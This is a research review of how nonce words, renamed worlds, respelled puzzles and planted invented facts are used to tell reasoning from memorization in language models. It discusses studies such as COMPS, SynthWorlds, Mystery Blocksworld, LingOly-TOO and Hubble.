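With a real verb, earlier examples would have affected the result. With "pilk", any difference between two models had to come from the one sentence each had read, so Misra and Kim could vary that sentence systematically, for example by replacing a noun with a pronoun. Doing this in a laboratory would take a great many children. The models' behaviour led Misra and Kim to predict that children's willingness to use the verb in the other pattern will depend on whether the order of the two things mentioned after the verb fits their prominence in the conversation, and that the first of the two will matter more. They designed experiments to test these predictions on children.

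### If a wug is a robin, can it fly?

Nonce words can also test whether a model infers a word's properties from context. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) first compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly." It then applies the property to a nonce word, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." No training text told the model that wugs can fly, so it has to infer this from what it learned about robins. Guessing would choose the right sentence in 50% of pairs.

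Across 22 models, average accuracy was 67.1% for the plain sentences about animals and, oddly, 68.9% for the harder versions with wugs. When a model got the plain sentence wrong, it still got the wug version right 41% of the time. In those cases it can't have been reasoning from its knowledge of robins, because it hadn't shown that knowledge on the plain sentence.

"Robin" and "fly" also often occur together, and a model could succeed by association alone, so Misra and colleagues added a second creature. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", a model should give a higher probability to the wug flying than to the dax flying. Accuracy fell to 47.2% with the sentences in this order, and was 59.2% when the dax sentence came first, further from the conclusion. With the dax sentence second, GPT-J, the largest of the main models, scored 26 points below chance. It usually gave the higher probability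 to the dax having the robin's properties, apparently because the dax was the last creature mentioned. These models are several generations old, and current ones may well manage the task. The design is still useful, because without the dax the results would have looked like successful reasoning.

Misra and colleagues used the words "wug", "dax", "blicket" and "fep" in equal numbers. Psychologists have used these words for decades, and a model trained on Wikipedia will have seen "wug" there. Berko drew the wug as a bird, so a model that links the word to birds could do better on questions about robins and worse on questions about whales. The researchers repeated the test with randomly generated words. Accuracy was about the same, and on average a model made the same choice with both sets of words in 80% of cases. They concluded that the choice of words had caused no noteworthy bias.

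That is true of the averages, but a fifth of the individual answers changed when only the nonce word was different. Rewording "A wug is a robin" as "A wug is a type of robin" changed just a tenth of them. A study with thousands of sentences can average out this much noise, but one with 20 sentences and a single nonce word probably can't.

### Plurals and verb forms

Pantelidou and colleagues gave a wug test to six models and 160 people to find out whether models do better in languages with simpler grammar or in languages with more speakers, which usually have more training text. The test covered Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 30 made-up nouns and 40 native speakers for each language. The nouns, such as "rospital", are fairly similar to real words.

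Five of the six models did about as well as people overall. The sixth, BERT, failed in every language, probably because it was built to fill a gap with a token from its fixed vocabulary, which doesn't contain words like "rospitals". Four models got every Spanish plural right. In English, the five models other than BERT did significantly better than the human participants, who averaged 85%, but some of the human errors had little to do with grammar, such as typing mistakes or writing "computer" when the made-up word was "fomputer".

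Without BERT, the models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. A statistical model based on the number of speakers fitted these results better than one based on grammatical complexity (Akaike information criterion 277.9 against 290.7, where lower is better). Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text matters more than grammatical complexity.

With only four languages, this is weak evidence. Both explanations predict that English should come first and Spanish second. They disagree only about the order of Greek and Catalan, because Greek has more speakers but also a more complex grammar. The models did better in Greek, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of speakers is also a rough substitute for the amount of training text, which nobody outside the companies could measure. In addition, the English items included "sungus",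 which both people and models sometimes made plural as "sungi", following "fungi". The researchers marked this as wrong, which lowered the English scores for a reason unrelated to either explanation.

Plurals are mostly regular, so Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) studied an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*. The verb *poner* (to put) has the stem *pon-* in most forms of the ordinary present tense, such as *pones* (you put). But "I put" is *pongo*, and the stem *pong-* also appears in all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga* and *pongas*. Nothing about the sound or meaning of these forms explains why "I put" shares a stem with the subjunctive.

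They trained five small neural networks from scratch on real Spanish verbs, about a tenth of which had this pattern, close to the proportion in the language. The networks differed mainly in how they processed grammatical labels such as "subjunctive" and "singular". The researchers gave all five the same task that 107 Spanish speakers did in a 2015 experiment, which was to produce a third form of a nonce verb from two given forms. Because the networks had no pretraining, the purpose of the nonce verbs here was to make the comparison with people fair, since neither had stored forms of these verbs.

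People produced the expected stem 33% of the time, and the networks did better, at 43 to 49%. People did best on the "I" form (37%) and worse on the subjunctive (27 to 29%). Three of the networks showed the opposite pattern, getting 79 to 88% of the subjunctive forms right and almost none of the "I" forms. The other two did about equally well on both.

The nonce verbs complicate this comparison because they switched between consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does, such as between *bus-* and *but-*. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate trouble with the verb pattern from trouble with these unfamiliar changes.

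### Rules, analogy and memory

Berko's results left open whether children used rules or copied similar words. Researchers can investigate this question further in language models because they can sometimes search all of a model's training text. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) searched the Pile, the public dataset used to train GPT-J.

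English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* ("availability") and those in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 nonce adjectives with each of these four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns for each adjective.

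They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler models trained on real adjectives and nouns from the Pile. One learns rules, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other stores examples and chooses based on the new word's similarity to them. Each model had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once and one that gave frequent words more weight. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version matched GPT-J's choice.

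| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, weighted by frequency | Examples, each word once | Examples, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

For adjectives with regular endings, all four models make identical predictions, so these cases can't show how GPT-J chooses between *-ity* and *-ness*. Results for the irregular endings favour the explanation that it relies on stored examples weighted by frequency. For the nonce adjective "pepulative", the rule models choose "pepulativity", since most similar adjectives take *-ity*. But the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times, and the weighted example model chooses "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

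Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy rather than by rules. The results on nonce words alone don't quite establish this. For *-ive*, the example model's lead over the better rule model was not statistically significant, and even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten of the irregular words. But the researchers also found that GPT-J's preferences among real words depended on the frequency of the individual word, even for regular endings. A rule that added *-ness* to every adjective in *-ish* wouldn't produce that effect. Hofmann and colleagues say that people differ from GPT-J because people generalize from the number of distinct words that follow a pattern, not from how often each one occurs.

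In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked inside three models to see how they make a more regular choice, between "a" and "an". The choice depends on sound rather than spelling, as in "an hour" but "a university", and the models had learned only from text.

They first trained a simple classifier to tell from a token's embedding whether the word starts with a vowel sound. They trained it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour", where it got 129 of 132 right. The classifier relies on a single direction in embedding space, so an embedding further along that direction counts as more vowel-like.

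Kim and Lee then made 500 nonce words that consisted only of embeddings, with no letters at all. If *z* is a random embedding with the statistical properties of real ones, and *d* is the direction (with length 1), the nonce embedding is

*z* − (*z* · *d*)*d* + *αd*

The first two terms remove the component of *z* along the vowel direction, and the last adds a chosen amount, *α*, of that direction. The researchers put the nonce token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the models translate it into English. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the sentence didn't indicate which one to use. As *α* increased, all three models switched from strongly preferring "a" to preferring "an". They can't have memorized the right article for these words, because the words were invented.

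A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that it has usually selected the noun by then. When they predicted the noun from the model's internal state just before the article, the right one was among their top five guesses about 90% of the time. When they changed the vowel component of that state, the model switched to the other article in up to 84 to 90% of cases. The nonce-word method also worked for similar choices in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

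Kim and Lee's embeddings were as new to the models as the ones that gave T5 trouble, but they resembled real embeddings statistically, and the models used them sensibly without further training. This suggests that T5's trouble came partly from the unnatural input, although choosing an article, as Kim and Lee's models did, is much easier than building a logical formula.

When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether a nonce word began with a vowel sound, changing *α* had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. The models could use the distinction without being able to report it. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but say they don't claim the models apply a symbolic rule.

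That restraint is justified because correct answers on nonce words, as with Berko's children, rule out simple recall but not analogy. For a regular pattern such as "a" and "an", a good rule and a good analogy give the same answers, so testing more nonce words won't show which one a model uses. Irregular patterns can show this, and the evidence so far, such as GPT-J's preference for "pepulativeness", favours analogy, although it comes mainly from one older model and one pair of English endings.

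## How does renaming everything separate reasoning from recall?

A nonce word can disguise a single noun, but most questions about the world depend on several connected facts, and changing one can contradict the others. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of changing Mozart's date of birth to 2025. The article on Beethoven would then need editing too, because Beethoven might have met Mozart in 1787.

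A renamed world avoids this problem because only the names change. If a model answers fewer questions correctly after the renaming, the obvious explanation is that it had been recalling some of the answers instead of working them out. The most detailed test of this kind is SynthWorlds, by Gu and colleagues, where Geoffrey Hinton is called Caleb Ardent.

### Building two parallel worlds

Gu and colleagues began with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between two entities, such as Ryan Reynolds and his birthplace, Vancouver. Their program started from the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages and followed links for 11 rounds, oversampling rare kinds of link. It then kept only the densest part of the network, where every entity has at least 19 links to others.

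A language model proposed a new name for each entity based on its type, such as "city". Some names contain other names, so the program renamed the shorter ones first. Once Vancouver had become Metronis, for example, George Vancouver, the city's namesake, could become Altheon Metronis. The program also shifted all dates by the same interval, so that parents were still older than their children. Ordinary nouns such as "dog" and "oxygen" stayed the same, since the model being tested is supposed to use general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors. A few ordinary nouns can reveal who a renamed entity is. Einsteinium, for example, can only be named after one scientist. The researchers removed pages with such leaks.

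Gu and colleagues next had a model write a page about each entity, using the invented names. A model that writes about Austria may add something about Vienna from memory, whereas for an invented country it has only the facts it was given. The program then labelled every name in the finished text and swapped in the real names, which produced two sets of pages that differed only in their names.

Finally, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini each renamed page, explained that it described something real under a false name, and asked what that thing was. They threw out every page the model identified, which left 6,290 pages in each world. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the text of 28 pages and found no contradictions.

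The questions also come in 1,200 pairs, each requiring two to four facts. One question is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" To answer it from the pages, a model needs one page for the birthplace and another for the origin of the city's name. The twin question replaces Ryan Reynolds with Derek Veylan, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

### The knowledge advantage gap

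Because the two worlds differ only in their names and dates, the knowledge advantage gap (the score with real names minus the score with invented ones) measures how much a model's score benefits from facts learned in training.

For questions, the score is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct answer's words that the model includes. If the correct answer is "George Vancouver" and a model answers "Captain George Vancouver", two of its three words are correct and nothing is missing, which gives an F1 of 80 out of 100.

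Gu and colleagues tested the models under four conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question. With one-step retrieval, a search program fetches pages once, before the model answers. With interleaved retrieval, the model alternates between reasoning and searching, so it can look up where Reynolds was born and then search for that city. In the reading condition, the model gets ten pages that include all the ones it needs.

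| Condition | GPT-5-mini: real | Invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Reading | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

In the closed-book test, a model has no pages to read, so it can only answer from memory or guess. The near-zero scores for invented names show that guessing doesn't work, so nearly all of the about 20 points scored with real names must come from pretraining.

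One-step retrieval raised all the scores but also widened the gap, partly because the search worked less well on invented names. In the GPT-5-mini runs, it found 56% of the necessary pages with real names and 45% with invented ones. The search program uses language models to index and compare text, so it has its own pretraining prior. Interleaved retrieval found 59% and 52%, and the gap shrank.

Gu and colleagues consider retrieval quality a main cause of the gap. Memory probably contributes directly too. If the search finds the page about Ryan Reynolds but misses the one about Vancouver, a model can still supply George Vancouver from memory, but it can't do the same for Derek Veylan.

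In a second task, which needed no search program, the model had to get from one page to another, such as from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, by clicking on links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones, a gap of 31.0 points. When it could also see the text of the pages, its success rate rose by 1.5 points to 52.3% with real names and by 10.8 points to 30.6% with invented ones, which narrowed the gap to 21.7 points. Seeing the text also narrowed the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 20.5 to 13.5 points.

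The models' written reasoning shows where some of this advantage came from. One model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area chose the link to Ghent because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini saw real names and only the links, it brought in at least one such outside entity in 48% of its steps.

### Why invented names won in the reading condition

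Gu and colleagues list overall question scores for four models. When given all the necessary pages, all four scored higher with invented names than with real ones, by 2.0 to 10.3 points. Their explanation is that a model may answer a question about a real person from memory instead of using the page it was given. It has nothing to remember about an invented name such as Caleb Ardent.

The scoring may also have contributed. Many real institutions have several accepted names, and a model loses points if it gives a different one from the answer key. This problem doesn't arise with an invented institution, which has only the name on its page.

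Whatever its cause, the result means that the gap is a net figure, because prior knowledge supplies some answers and leads to errors on others. A gap of zero would therefore not prove that a model had made no use of prior knowledge. The reading scores also show that these models could follow a chain of invented names without difficulty, so it is less likely that strange names alone caused the deficits in the other conditions.

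This kind of diagnosis requires a real counterpart for comparison, which some invented worlds lack. The program by Gong and colleagues generates characters with random family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and uses templates to write a short page about each one. A logic program works out the answers to questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of David?" Each test can use a new world, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

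The best of four models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 52 F1 with all the pages for 50 characters in the prompt. The models were almost perfect on the simplest questions and got worse as the number of reasoning steps grew. They had no facts about the invented world to recall at any level of difficulty, so lost recall can't explain that decline. But the knowledge advantage gap can't be calculated from these scores without knowing how the models would have done on an equivalent set of real families.

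### Disguising the actions in a puzzle

A model may have learned to rely on the names of actions as well as those of people and places. In Blocksworld, an old test for planning programs, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Action names such as "pick up" and "unstack" indicate what the actions do. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a disguised version to find out whether models plan abstractly or rely on those meanings. The idea came from the Mystery domain, a planning puzzle by Drew McDermott.

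In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack". In the prompt from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an attack requires "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony", and it causes "Pain". The three conditions stand for nothing being on top of the block, the block being on the table and the hand being empty. A second version uses random strings of letters instead of misleading words.

Early models solved almost none of the renamed problems. In a revised version of *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, GPT-4 solved 4.3% of 600 problems when the names were replaced with misleading words and 2% when they were replaced with random strings. The paper concluded that any success models had on ordinary Blocksworld was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning.

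That conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems from eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
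| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program and a winner of the field's 2023 competition, does not use the meanings of names. It scored the same on the original and renamed problems, which confirms that renaming did not make them formally harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it even on the renamed problems.

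Random strings don't hide a puzzle's structure, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It could then have used strategies it had learned for them. If this had helped much, renaming should have lowered its score more in the four domains it never recognized. But the score fell by seven problems in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the unrecognized domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognized ones. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to account for the model's good results.

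### Respelling a language

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the spelling of whole languages in 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In these puzzles, school students get phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations and have to work out the rules. They can do this without knowing the language. But GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so it could answer a puzzle about Welsh without working out the rules.

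Swapping letters at random could make a puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. A solver can spot this pattern because the two vowels in each pair are pronounced similarly. Khouja and colleagues therefore allowed whole pairs to be swapped but never split. They wrote rules like this for every puzzle and produced up to six respelled versions of each.

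The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 had the top score on the respelled puzzles, 0.48. The drop varied widely between languages. Averaged across models, it was 0.59 for a Japanese puzzle and 0.57 for an Italian one, while some respellings of a Navajo puzzle raised scores. Among the harder puzzles, languages with more speakers had larger drops. We would expect this if the models had been using knowledge of the languages, since languages with more speakers usually have more training text.

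### Logic with blargs and zimons

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are actually false. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which is called belief bias.

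In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models syllogisms with believable, unbelievable and nonsense content. Both groups showed belief bias. Nonsense content should remove that bias, since nobody has beliefs about invented things, but both groups were also slightly too ready to call nonsense arguments valid. An experimenter who used only invalid nonsense arguments could mistake this second bias for poor logic.

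The best recent models have little belief bias left. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense terms. In one, the premises are that all blargs are zimons and all glorps are blargs, and the conclusion is that some zimons are not glorps. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy where they conflict. The difference was under 2 percentage points for the top models and as high as 46.9 for a weak one. Small models still have trouble with this task, as *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

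These figures may not measure belief bias alone. Poddar and colleagues classed nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so a valid argument about blargs counts as a conflict between logic and belief. A model that rejects anything unfamiliar would get a high bias score without having any beliefs about blargs. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by treating nonsense as a third condition.

### What else could lower the scores?

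Renaming prevents the model from recalling answers, but it also changes other things. The table lists four possible causes of a drop in performance and a comparison that would test each one.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Lost recall | Ask the same questions without the documents or clues, with real and with invented names |
| Longer token sequences | Match the number of tokens in the real and invented names, or split both into single characters |
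| Lost helpful meaning | Compare random strings with new names that keep the meaning, such as "grab" for "pick up" |
| Confusing replacements | Compare misleading words with random strings, and try several sets of replacements |

Gu and colleagues' closed-book condition is a test of the first kind. Khouja and colleagues ran another by removing the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly with the original spelling, but only 2% after respelling. One of its correct answers was the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales", which it evidently knew already.

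To test whether models had also memorized the puzzles themselves, the researchers obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they appeared online and respelled them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09. Neither model could have memorized the answers, so the drops must have another cause. Perhaps the respelling kept the models from using what they knew about the languages.

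Most people don't know these languages, so lost recall is unlikely to explain a drop in their scores when the puzzles are respelled. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six easy puzzles. Those with respelled versions scored almost 6 percentage points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers suggest that unusual combinations of letters make a puzzle seem harder. On the same six puzzles, reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) lost about as much as people did. Unfamiliarity could account for the models' entire drop on these puzzles, though probably not for drops as large as the one in Japanese.

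Tokens are harder to rule out as a cause of the drop in scores. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually breaks respelled text into more pieces, and less familiar ones. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by forcing it to process the foreign words one character at a time. This lowered its scores, and they concluded that tokens alone don't explain the drop from respelling, but their results leave room for doubt. With normal tokens, respelling reduced the score from 0.087 to 0.050. With single characters it fell from 0.053 to 0.035, and with dashes between the letters from 0.051 to 0.045. The drop was smaller when both versions were split in the same way, as we would expect if tokens were partly responsible, but it could also be smaller because those scores were already so low.

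The larger drops for widely spoken languages don't show which explanation is right either. Both predict this pattern, because a tokenizer also has better-fitting tokens for languages with more training text.

The two versions of Mystery Blocksworld provide the most direct evidence on whether renaming hurts models by removing helpful meaning or by adding confusing meaning. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on all three forms of the puzzle. The model solved 97.8% of problems with ordinary words, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. Random strings were harder than misleading words, even though a random string suggests nothing and a word like "attack" suggests the wrong action. Most of the drop therefore probably came from losing the helpful words or from the longer token sequences, rather than from confusion. However, the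 misleading version had been public for over a year, and o1-preview may have seen it in training.

Replacement words can cause problems of their own. When *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld, a safety filter stopped the reply and rated it as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". Scoring this as a failed plan would have measured the filter rather than the model's ability to plan. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that putting facts in the prompt had less of an advantage over fine-tuning when the facts used nonsense words, and suggests that such words may interfere with reasoning over long contexts.

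Testing several sets of replacements can show how much the results depend on which set is used. In *Linguini*, Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues (2024) took 16 language puzzles that Claude 3 Opus had solved well and rewrote them in four other alphabets. The model's average score was 85.7 in the Latin alphabet, 65.3 in Greek, 63.3 in Georgian, 56.1 in Cyrillic and 38.8 in Armenian. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked the model's highest-scoring puzzles. For nearly all of these languages, the new alphabets all remove the familiar spelling equally, so lost recall can't explain the 26.5-point difference between Greek and Armenian. Sánchez and colleagues suggest differences in tokens and flaws in their letter-by-letter conversion as possible causes.

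One of the puzzles was about Georgian. The model scored 80 on it in Latin letters, between 0 and 13 in Armenian, Greek and Cyrillic, and 100 in the Georgian alphabet. This is only one puzzle, but the scores are hard to explain unless the model knew some Georgian.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, looked for recall without changing any names. They deleted one example from each of 53 Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, choosing the one whose loss would affect the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. By their measure, 46 of the puzzles had at least one example that questions depended on in this way. They told three frontier models to decline any question that the remaining examples couldn't answer. The models rarely declined and often gave the correct answer anyway.

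The models may have recalled the missing word or worked it out from related forms elsewhere in the puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova's measure treats each written word as a unit, so it would miss such clues. Deleting the same example from a respelled puzzle could separate the two explanations, because a model could no longer recall the missing word but could still work it out from the remaining clues.

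## What do invented facts show about how training stores knowledge?

Replacing real names with invented ones keeps a model from using facts it already has. Researchers can also use invented entities to give a model new facts and track what happens to them. They add facts about these entities to the training text in known amounts, then ask questions whose wording never appeared there, so the model can't answer just by continuing a sentence it has seen.

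In an early version of this experiment, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, 2020) trained BERT from scratch on facts made of arbitrary strings instead of real language. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object. They generated 800,000 random facts and put some into the training text once, others twice, and so on up to 100 times. A scaled-down BERT, too small to store them all, learned the frequent facts and missed the rare ones. But the test used the same strings as the training text with the object missing, so it measured memory for exact sequences and couldn't show whether a model can use a fact in a new sentence.

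### Memorizing a biography without learning its facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, one for each detail, and each sentence followed one of about 50 templates. Many of the universities and employers were real, such as MIT and Meta.

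Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. The fine-tuning taught the model how to answer questions. They then tested it on questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

When trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed. Giving each person five varied biographies solved the problem.

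| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the details in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the details in random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a classifier could predict the employer about 2% of the time from earlier points, and 99.5% of the time from the point just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the details before it rather than to the person, so a question that mentioned only the name didn't give it enough information to recall the employer. The exception was the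 birth date, which always came straight after the name. The model answered 33% of those questions correctly. After training on five varied biographies, the classifiers could predict nearly all the details before the biography had mentioned any of them.

A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if its training data includes several biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about these "celebrities". Accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the extra text has to be similar in kind.

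So a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from a model's weights. If an experimenter trains a model on one article about an invented scientist and compares what it recalls with what it recalls about Marie Curie, the comparison is partly between facts seen in one wording and facts seen in thousands. Synthetic document fine-tuning avoids this problem by generating many different documents about the same claim.

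### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help with every kind of question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed "Abyssal Melodies", even with paraphrases added to the training data.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. On its own, this gap could arise because people write far more often that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother than that Tom Cruise is her son. The experiment with invented celebrities rules out that explanation, because the experimenters chose which way round to write every sentence.

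A model can learn to reverse facts if its training includes enough examples of reversal. Kassner and colleagues trained BERT on many pairs such as "Barack married Michelle" and "Michelle married Barack", again with strings in place of names. When they withheld one half of a pair, BERT supplied it 98% of the time. But when they added relations that clearly held in only one direction, BERT still treated about 85% of the test facts with those relations as reversible. BERT uses the text on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-3 uses only the text that comes before, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

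### Planting facts during pretraining

The small model in the biography experiment was trained almost entirely on biographies, whereas a normal model's training data scatters facts among a huge amount of unrelated text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this more usual case with OLMo, whose developers have published its training data and copies saved partway through training. They resumed pretraining a saved copy on the original data and inserted invented passages every 100 steps. (In each step, the model processes one batch of text and adjusts its weights.) Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some in ten paraphrases, and some only once.

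For each passage there were 15 test sentences with a phrase missing, five at each of three depths:

- memorization, where the sentence comes straight from the passage
- semantic generalization, where the sentence is a paraphrase
- compositional generalization, where the model has to combine several sentences from the passage

Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of the missing phrase after every step. It jumped soon after each exposure, then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for memorization and smallest for composition. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than paraphrasing it, but the log probability also fell further afterwards, and by step 2,000 the two methods had produced similar log probabilities.

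To compare rates of forgetting, they calculated how much of the gain was left at a given time:

share retained = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

This share fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 after the peak as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the 7-billion-parameter model saved after 500 billion tokens, the slope for memorization was 0.25 after training on identical passages and 0.21 after training on paraphrases, so the model forgot more slowly after paraphrases. But in the copy saved after 1.5 trillion tokens, the slope for reworded sentences was 0.21 either way, and the model forgot compositional facts slightly faster after paraphrases.

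The gains from repeated exposure to a fact add up only if the fact comes up again before the model has lost the previous gain, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn so little about obscure subjects. Their threshold is only an extrapolation, made by extending the fitted lines to zero. Some of their passages were also implausible. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, a description that a model trained on text about the real Mars may assign a low probability.

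In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained complete models with and without planted text. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens), and planted text or none. The planted material includes book passages, test questions and biographies of made-up people such as Dora Sloan, who has a birthday, a university and an email address. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 matching documents from the original corpus.

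This design gives two kinds of control. A researcher can compare a model with its twin, or compare texts that appeared 16 times with similar texts that the same draw left out. With naturally occurring text, it's hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it appeared often or because it was simple. Random assignment removes that doubt. (Publishers can use planted facts as a watermark for the same reason.)

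Wei and colleagues found that the effect of repeating a text depends on the size of the corpus. A text that appeared 16 times among 500 billion tokens was usually memorized less well than one that appeared 16 times among 100 billion. The finished model hadn't memorized texts planted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized texts planted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. Both results fit the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured. They also mean that knowing a model saw a fact 16 times tells us little unless we also know when it saw the fact and how much other text it was trained on.

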